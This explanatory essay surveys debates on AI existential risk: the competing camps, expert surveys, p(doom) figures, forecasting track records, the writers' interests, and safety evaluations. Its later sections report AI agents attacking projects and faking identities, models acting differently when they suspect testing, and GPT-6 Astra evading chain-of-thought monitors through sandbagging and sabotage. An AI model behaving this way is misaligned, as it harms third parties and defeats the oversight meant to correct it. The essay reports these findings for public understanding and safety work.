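Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at some things, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

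But they haven't given up the framework. They think known methods of AI control, security measures that limit what an agent can do whatever its goals, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They would put additional money into control before alignment, though they don't claim control is a solved problem. They also think the incidents support their third premise, because the "rogue" agents attracted enormous publicity while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

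That last point is only partly convincing, because small early failures are useful as warnings only if somebody sees them. The Hugging Face attack became public quickly, but some victims of the other incidents never noticed them.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology. They could disagree about how AI is likely to advance even if they agreed about every current model.

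### LeCun and Marcus: present methods won't get there

LeCun and Marcus have argued with each other for years, but they share a doubt about language models:

1. Today's leading models get most of their ability from predicting text.
2. Prediction leaves out something essential. For LeCun it is a model of the physical world that a system can use to plan, and for Marcus it is reliable reasoning about unfamiliar cases.
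3. More data and computing power won't supply what is missing.
4. So present methods won't produce human-level AI, let alone superintelligence.

But they disagree about the danger. Marcus thinks unreliable AI is already dangerous, so he wants an agency to vet it. LeCun thinks people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and some of his reasons have nothing to do with language models. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his case from a podcast interview. He expects AI to develop gradually and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If someone uses AI to manipulate people, he expects the targets' own AI assistants to block it, much as a filter blocks spam.

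Recent results make the technical claim harder to defend. Clark describes a test in which an agent must work out the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agent gets one heating experiment and a simulator, and can run up to four more experiments. Without telling the agent, the testers sometimes give it a simulator with the wrong physics, such as one that ignores a glued joint in the sample. To do well, the agent has to notice that its model of the world is wrong, which is close to the ability LeCun and Marcus say is missing. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

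Marcus could fairly answer that all the other models were unreliable at those settings, and that this is one narrow laboratory problem. Clark also co-founded the company that makes one of the two models that succeeded. Still, their success weakens the claim that language models can't do this. Developers have also moved partly away from the first premise, since they now do a lot of training by reinforcement learning on tasks.

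Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, superintelligence could still be near, because someone might find a better method. LeCun founded a company to look for one. The Hugging Face attack also didn't require superintelligence. A reader persuaded by the technical doubts should therefore ask which of the four kinds of harm they make less likely. For example, they don't reduce the risk that a bad recruiting tool will wrongly reject a job applicant.

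### Gebru, Bender and others: talk of extinction is a distraction

This argument is about public debate, so its truth doesn't depend much on what future AI can do:

1. AI products are harming people now, and researchers have documented the harm.
2. Extinction is speculative, and there is only so much public attention to go round.
3. Talk of extinction suits AI companies, because it costs them less than fixing their products.
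4. So warnings about extinction draw attention away from people who need help, and writers should concentrate on present harm.

Bender and Hanna made this argument in a 2023 article for *Scientific American*, and *Nature* made a similar one in an editorial that year. An essay in *Undark* asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the call to worry about existential risk. One answer it gives is that a hypothetical threat demands far less sacrifice from them than the immediate harms do.

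Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ only in content. Everyone then rated the risks.

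The headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (a p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). It did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

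A blogger worried about existential risk wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, but Gebru and Bender also worry about distraction among legislators, newspapers and funders. Survey participants didn't have to choose between present and long-term risks, as a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill does. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test whether talk of extinction helps companies.

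There is decent evidence against one version of the argument, that frightening headlines make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. The version about institutions is still open, and someone could investigate it by looking at committee agendas and grants.

### What 111 AI experts said

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found no established process for working out what experts on AI policy agree on, comparable to the international panel that climate scientists have. Anyone who wants to know what the experts think therefore has to rely on surveys. Most surveys collect dates and probabilities, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the beliefs behind them.

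Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and collected 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. They rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, then read one of four randomly assigned passages about AI and rated the statements again.

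The answers formed two clusters. People in one tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They agreed that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The clusters are looser than those descriptions suggest. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Many respondents shared LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about those methods at the time of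 the survey.

Field's most quotable finding is that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety research. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off. Among the rest, 41% did. For instrumental convergence, 63% of respondents had at most heard the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is a mistake worth knowing about before quoting the figure.)

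The data give little support to Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with agreeing that the risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their opinions barely changed, though that is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

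The sample is also a problem. Roughly nine in ten of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. All the respondents answered before the incidents of 2026.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and her co-authors studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. They had several language models break the guests' arguments about AI into premises and label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

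Next, the researchers paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic argument that a different speaker made on the same topic, and had the models find where the two contradicted each other. They counted "root disagreements", which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. There were 9,182 pairs on existential risk, and the conclusions conflicted in 82% of them.

If people disagreed about everything equally, each kind of premise would cause disagreement in proportion to how often it came up. The table shows how often each kind came up and how much disagreement it caused, for existential risk and for jobs. It leaves out definitions.

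| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests spent a lot of time on facts but seldom disagreed about them. On existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements concerned forecasts or cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues cite the example of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

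In the debate over artificial companions, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, claimed that chatbots reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, didn't dispute that, but he doubted that comfort from a machine was the same good as comfort from a person. Values and definitions seemed to matter more here than in the other two debates, but the sample was too small to be sure.

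The method has limits. Fridman chooses his guests, and the conversations lean towards science and technology. Language models did most of the sorting and guessed at premises that speakers never stated, and people leave values unstated more often than anything else. But the researchers cite a separate project in which opposing experts talked for months and also found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes.

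A more important limit, for anyone judging proposals, is that the researchers studied arguments about risk rather than proposals. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be bad, so values can't divide people much on that topic. Values may divide people a great deal over how much growth or freedom to give up for a small reduction in the chance of extinction, or over whose problems a government should deal with first. The dispute between Gebru and the people worried about extinction is partly about values in this way.

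The events of summer 2026 came too late for the study, but they fit its main result rather well. Amodei and Kapoor roughly agree on what OpenAI's agents did, but Amodei drew an alarming forecast from it, while Kapoor drew a lesson about security.

### Questions that place a new writer

Readers should be able to use these questions to place most new writers after an article or two. A writer who never answers any of them may be worth reading for news, but probably not for views on AI risk.

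- Does the writer expect AI to improve in small steps or in a sudden jump? Yudkowsky and Soares need something like a jump, and Narayanan says his framework would fail if one came.
- Can present methods produce AI that matches people? LeCun and Marcus say no. If the writer agrees, see whether they have considered a new method.
- Will training give AI systems goals that their developers didn't choose, and would better training fix this?
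- Could people contain a very capable system by limiting what it can reach? Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they can, provided companies invest enough in control.
- Will failures be small and visible enough to learn from before a disaster?
- Whose harm comes first, and does the writer think that attention to one kind takes it away from another?
- What could happen in the next two years that would change the writer's mind?

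## Checking forecasts, expertise and interests

A reader who has found the premise on which two writers disagree still has to judge which of them is right. People who have studied AI for decades disagree about whether it will improve in a sudden jump, and a layperson can't settle that with a few hours of reading but can compare the experts themselves. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what others think of their competence, their interests, and their track records.

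### Using the five kinds of evidence

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to judge, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that only a specialist can check them. A novice can still follow how experts respond to each other. If one rebuts each of the other's points and the other never manages a reply, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because debaters and coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. So a written exchange in which each side quotes the other is usually better evidence than a podcast.

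Other people's assessments include degrees, prizes and the opinions of colleagues. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now fear a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger, so readers can't use the prize to choose between their views. The prize is excellent evidence that all three understand how neural networks learn, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how companies and governments will behave, which their forecasts also depend on.

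Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can confirm the prediction now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it was right. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that laypeople don't. Track records can't confirm the claim about AI that people most want to check, that it will kill everyone, because nobody would be alive to see that the forecast was right.

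The 2024 reply *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up the problem as Goldman framed it. Goldman's list is better for exposing weak reasons to trust someone than for choosing which of thirty people to trust.

### When agreement adds nothing

Suppose an expert would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. A warning is then twice as likely if the danger is real, so a reader who thought the danger was 50% likely should raise that estimate to about 67%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently gives the same warning, the odds double again and the estimate should rise to 80%.

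Now suppose that the second expert simply believes whatever the first one does. The second warning would have come whether or not the danger was real, so the reader should stay at 67%. A hundred more followers wouldn't change that. Goldman shows this with a formula for the weight of two experts, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis H:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)

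The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion and the second is what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. This holds even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Y's agreement counts if Y has separate evidence, or has checked X's reasoning for errors and would have caught some of them.

This matters a great deal for AI risk, because the people most worried about it often know each other and read the same things. Joseph Carlsmith is unusually frank about this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work, and says the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected" for being concerned about them. He tried to allow for this in his estimates but admits that it's difficult.

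The same network appears in research meant to compare the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had sceptical and concerned forecasters spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned experts were referred by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by the wider effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Agreement among these experts is therefore weak evidence, though their arguments may still be good.

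Sceptics have the same problem. Nine of the eleven sceptics in that project were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. Superforecasters often discuss a question as a team before giving final answers. The discussion may catch mistakes, or it may just pull everyone towards the same number, and an outsider can't tell from the median which happened.

Agreement across camps is stronger evidence than agreement within one. After the Hugging Face attack, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had been too confident in companies' precautions. Readers can learn more about those precautions from this concession than from another safety researcher's warning, because Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier view gave them reason to resist the conclusion.

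### What a p(doom) figure means

A p(doom) is one person's degree of belief after weighing the arguments, because there is no record of past civilisations from which to calculate a rate. A doctor who gives a patient a 10% chance of complications, by contrast, is usually relying on data from past patients. A p(doom) can be quite unstable. Carlsmith says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he happened to be thinking about.

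To compare two probability estimates, a reader needs to know what event each one covers, what would cause it, the deadline, and whether the estimate assumes that something else has happened first. Many writers use the term "existential catastrophe", which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It includes extinction, but also a future in which people survive with no say over what happens to them. A person's estimate for extinction should therefore never be higher than their estimate for existential catastrophe from the same cause by the same date.

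Several people have given numerical answers to Carlsmith's question or a similar-sounding one. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives a much higher figure than Carlsmith did. Open Philanthropy later paid for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report, and he published their estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The blogger Scott Alexander gave his own figure and Toby Ord's in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten.

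| Source of the figure | Figure | Event | Deadline | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Nothing |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Over 10% | Same | 2070 | Nothing |
| Soares | 77% | Roughly the same | 2070 | Nothing |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 1% | Same | 2070 | Nothing |
| The same superforecasters | 6% | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 |
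| Alexander | 33% | Extinction caused by AI | None given | Nothing |
| Ord, as Alexander reports him | 16% | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Nothing |

The superforecasters' two figures, 6% and 1%, could be consistent. The 6% is the risk if AGI arrives by 2070, which they give a 40% chance, so it contributes about 2.4% overall (0.40 × 0.06). The later deadline and the different definition could account for the rest of the gap. A writer could make superforecasters sound worried or unworried by choosing which figure to quote.

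Figures also change as people repeat them. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives one chance in six of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Alexander restates this as a chance of extinction by 2100, a narrower event with an earlier deadline. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* raised a related problem, that an author can lower a risk estimate just by defining the risk narrowly and leaving the rest in another category.

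The largest difference between two forecasts can be their deadlines. A 10% chance spread evenly over fifty years is about 0.2% a year, whereas a 10% chance every year for fifty years would make the event almost certain. In November 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, which is far more alarming than Carlsmith's "over 10%" by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six steps

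Most people who state a p(doom) don't show how they got it. Carlsmith did, which makes his figure useful even to those who think it's wrong. He broke the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The table compares his estimates with those the superforecasters gave in May 2023. The third column shows the running product of his estimates.

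| Step | Carlsmith | Running total | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. A version that won't seek power is much harder to build than a dangerous version that looks attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% |
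| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. The product falls quickly even when every step is likely. Someone who thought each step 90% likely would get 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and would need nearly 96% at every step to reach 77%.

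Carlsmith told readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for each step gave answers ranging from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his overall figure had risen above 10%, which doubled the headline number. But his estimate moved so much with his mood that the change is not a precise measurement.

Soares objects to the method as well as the answer. He thinks splitting an argument into many steps biases the result downwards, an error he and Yudkowsky call the multi-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, and they forget that if the first few steps came true, they would have reason to trust the rest of the story a lot more. A cautious person who gives every step 50% gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six, although the risk hasn't changed. Soares gave his own three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which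 multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was a bit low.

Carlsmith replies that some predictions do need several things to go a particular way, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Nobody should assign that a high probability merely because multiplying many probabilities might give a biased estimate. He also tried a three-step version of his argument and again got about 5%, though he concedes that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

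Both are right up to a point, and the superforecasters' answers show why. Their figures for the six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall probability was 1%, five times higher. Using medians could explain some of the gap, since multiplying the median answers for each step doesn't give the median of everyone's totals. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees only the product has reason to suspect that the method pushed it down. Listing six things that must all go well for humanity to survive can just as easily create the opposite bias, making survival look too unlikely.

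The estimates for each step are more informative than the total. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, including how hard it is to build a safe system, and far less worried about the last three. So the main dispute is over whether people would stop dangerous systems before the damage became enormous. The last step, whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is partly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith says this makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

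Carlsmith changed his view only slightly after seeing the superforecasters' answers. He didn't find the written arguments persuasive, and he pointed out that superforecasters have less of a record on distant questions. But he also acknowledged that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least somewhat less worried.

### How the forecasts have turned out

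The best-known test of forecasters on these subjects is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Alexander's comparison, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 1%, and the experts put it at about 6%. Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause.

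Nobody can grade those answers yet, but the tournament also included questions with earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

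| What AI systems were tested on | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This doesn't show that forecasters are generally too cautious about technology, because the same people expected too much of green energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

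The experts' better results on AI don't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-range risks. Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. So track records, the evidence Goldman favours, are not much help so far on extinction, where a novice most needs them. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

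A second discouraging result is that individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped considerably, but even the median didn't beat the trend rule. Anyone who boasts of their predictions should have to show that they did better than that rule.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, is a good case to try this on because it makes so many dated predictions. In it, AI agents at a fictional company called OpenBrain take over more and more of the company's research and produce a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the race between the United States and China continues and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, which leaves a small group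 of people with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said at publication that their own median dates for AGI were somewhat later than the scenario's.

Early in 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They judged that measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. For instance, they had expected a score of 85% on one coding test by the middle of 2025, and the best system got about 75%. They thought most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, although they graded it themselves. It covers only the easier predictions, because the ones that made the scenario famous, about AI taking over research and escaping control, are for 2027 and later.

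Sceptics' forecasts should be checked in the same way. In January 2022, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman podcast that language models, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 ordinary chatbots could answer that question, so he was clearly wrong on a point he uses to explain why language models will fail. He may still be right that they don't properly understand the physical world, but he'd need a new test to show it.

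Marcus has done better. In March 2024 he made seven predictions for the rest of the year, including price wars between developers, modest profits, no reliable cure for models making things up, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Those four held up well. He also predicted no massive advance, which is harder to score because people may disagree about whether o1, a model OpenAI announced that September, was one. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

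Marcus mostly predicted that things would go on much as before. The tournament suggests that this is usually a good bet over a single year, but that doesn't mean he can recognise the year when it will be a bad one. Similarly, a forecaster who expects upheaval can predict it too early several times and still be right that it will come.

### Shares, donations, books and government posts

An interest is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't show which of the favourable reports were wrong, and companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs that already looked promising.

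Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 made the largest personal interest in this debate fairly easy to measure. The company's seven co-founders, including Amodei, together own about 10% of it, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each $1 change in the share price changes their combined wealth by about $1.8 billion.

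It is less clear which way this should push Amodei's opinions. Slower development could reduce Anthropic's sales, but warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a law that binds every company might hurt a smaller rival more. Critics have accused him of both kinds of self-interest. If self-interest could explain anything he said, it can't explain why he took a particular position.

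His conduct is better evidence. On 30 November he recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the 14-day wait might get longer. We would expect a commercial interest to show in the difference between those numbers, though there may be good reasons for starting low, such as not wanting to fall behind companies that don't wait at all.

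On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company's structure gives him some protection from other shareholders, since the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But he still has a financial interest in his own shares, most of which he can't sell for up to a year. Many of the company's researchers now own shares too, and newspapers will often quote them without mentioning it.

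The table of thirty lists the interests of people with less money at stake, and people on both sides have books to sell. Yudkowsky made his argument long before he had his current book to promote, so royalties are a poor explanation for it. LeCun's company will do well if language models prove a dead end. Hinton's investment in Cohere would presumably gain from enthusiasm for AI, so his warnings go against his financial interest.

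When someone speaks against their own interest, it's good evidence that they mean it. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal should settle any doubt about his sincerity, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are right, since many sincere people have been wrong about the end of the world.

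Both sides of the debate also spend money on elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws and started in 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Donations like these show which laws a donor wants, but not whether those laws are good. A reader who dismisses one donor's arguments because of the money has to dismiss the other's too.

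A government post creates a different kind of pressure, because officials are expected to defend the government's policy whatever they think of it. Sacks had both kinds of interest in 2025, when he advised the White House on AI while remaining a partner in a venture capital firm, under waivers of the usual ethics rules. Xue Lan advises a government that he can't safely attack in public. Such people often reveal more of their own views in what they wrote before they took the job or after they left it.

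A writer's track record, expertise and interests matter more when readers have to take the writer's word for something. Amodei says that delaying Anthropic's next model helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Outsiders can't count those problems, so his stake in the company is a good reason to be cautious and to want assessors such as METR, which Anthropic agreed to admit in October, to look for themselves. But anyone can examine his argument that one company can't slow down for long while its rivals speed up, and his stake makes that argument no better or worse.

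## Judging technical proposals

Technical proposals should be easier to check than forecasts, because someone can try a method and publish the results. For almost any proposal, it helps to ask which models anyone has tried the method on, and whether it would still work on a model that was trying to defeat it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the best place to start for a list of what researchers want to work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July after a meeting in Singapore. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Yao and Xue, who want quite different things from governments.

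### Tests before release

Evaluations come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave. In an uplift study, researchers give the model to one group of people but not to another, then compare how well the groups do at a task such as planning a biological attack. Uplift studies are slow, but they come closest to measuring what someone would gain by misusing the model.

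All of these methods can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it's safe, because the model may behave worse than testers have seen. In one competition, people found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed that GPT-4o had started agreeing with users so readily that it affirmed self-harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability.

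A newer problem is that models recognise tests and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

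A bad result is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated a difficult hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked unrelated open-source projects, sometimes inventing fake identities to win the developers' trust. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so AISI can't yet say whether it would attack real projects. Anthropic's models had wrongly decided that the real internet was fake, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation isn't very reassuring.

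One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each write a new one. Astra's turns drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's drew 73. The simulation was good but imperfect. A judging model mistook Astra's version for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model did so, the gap in flags stayed about the same. This is better evidence than an invented scenario provides, though nobody can exclude the tasks in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

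### Looking inside the model

Interpretability means reading a model's internal workings. In a simple version, researchers feed a model many statements known to be true or false, record the numbers it computes as it processes them, and look for a pattern that separates the two groups. If the pattern holds for new statements, it gives a rough gauge of what the model treats as true. If a model outputs a statement that the gauge marks as false, the model may be lying. Without the gauge, it would just look mistaken. The gauge can mislead, because the pattern might track something that often coincides with truth, such as what most people would say.

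Interpretability was one of the favourite research directions of the specialists McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024. Some developers now use it to supplement their tests and to monitor models as they run. Bengio and colleagues are lukewarm, because it's unclear how often it beats simpler methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Readers of an impressive interpretability result should check whether the researchers compared their method with one of these simpler ones.

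### Reading what the model writes to itself

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read it and alert a person if it finds, say, a plan to cheat. Most of what we know about why the Hugging Face agents acted as they did comes from text like this.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and does so honestly. Models have given logical explanations for answers they actually got from a hint, such as a pattern in which the right option was always B. If a developer trains a model to write reasoning that passes the monitor, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and still misbehave. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

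In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning had become harder. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the earlier model Sol had and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Astra can also do more than Sol could without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor only its actions to check. A monitor can spot a deleted database that way, but deliberately poor research is hard to tell from an honest failure.

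These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI asked Astra to be evasive, so they don't show that Astra hides things without being asked. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a misdeed that takes a lot of thought should still leave a trace. The report deserves some trust because it is bad news about the company's own product.

OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by judging the models' written reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could reflect Astra's reasoning revealing less rather than less misbehaviour. OpenAI is now looking at whether it could monitor a model's internal activity instead, which would give interpretability a more specific use.

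### Bengio's Scientist AI

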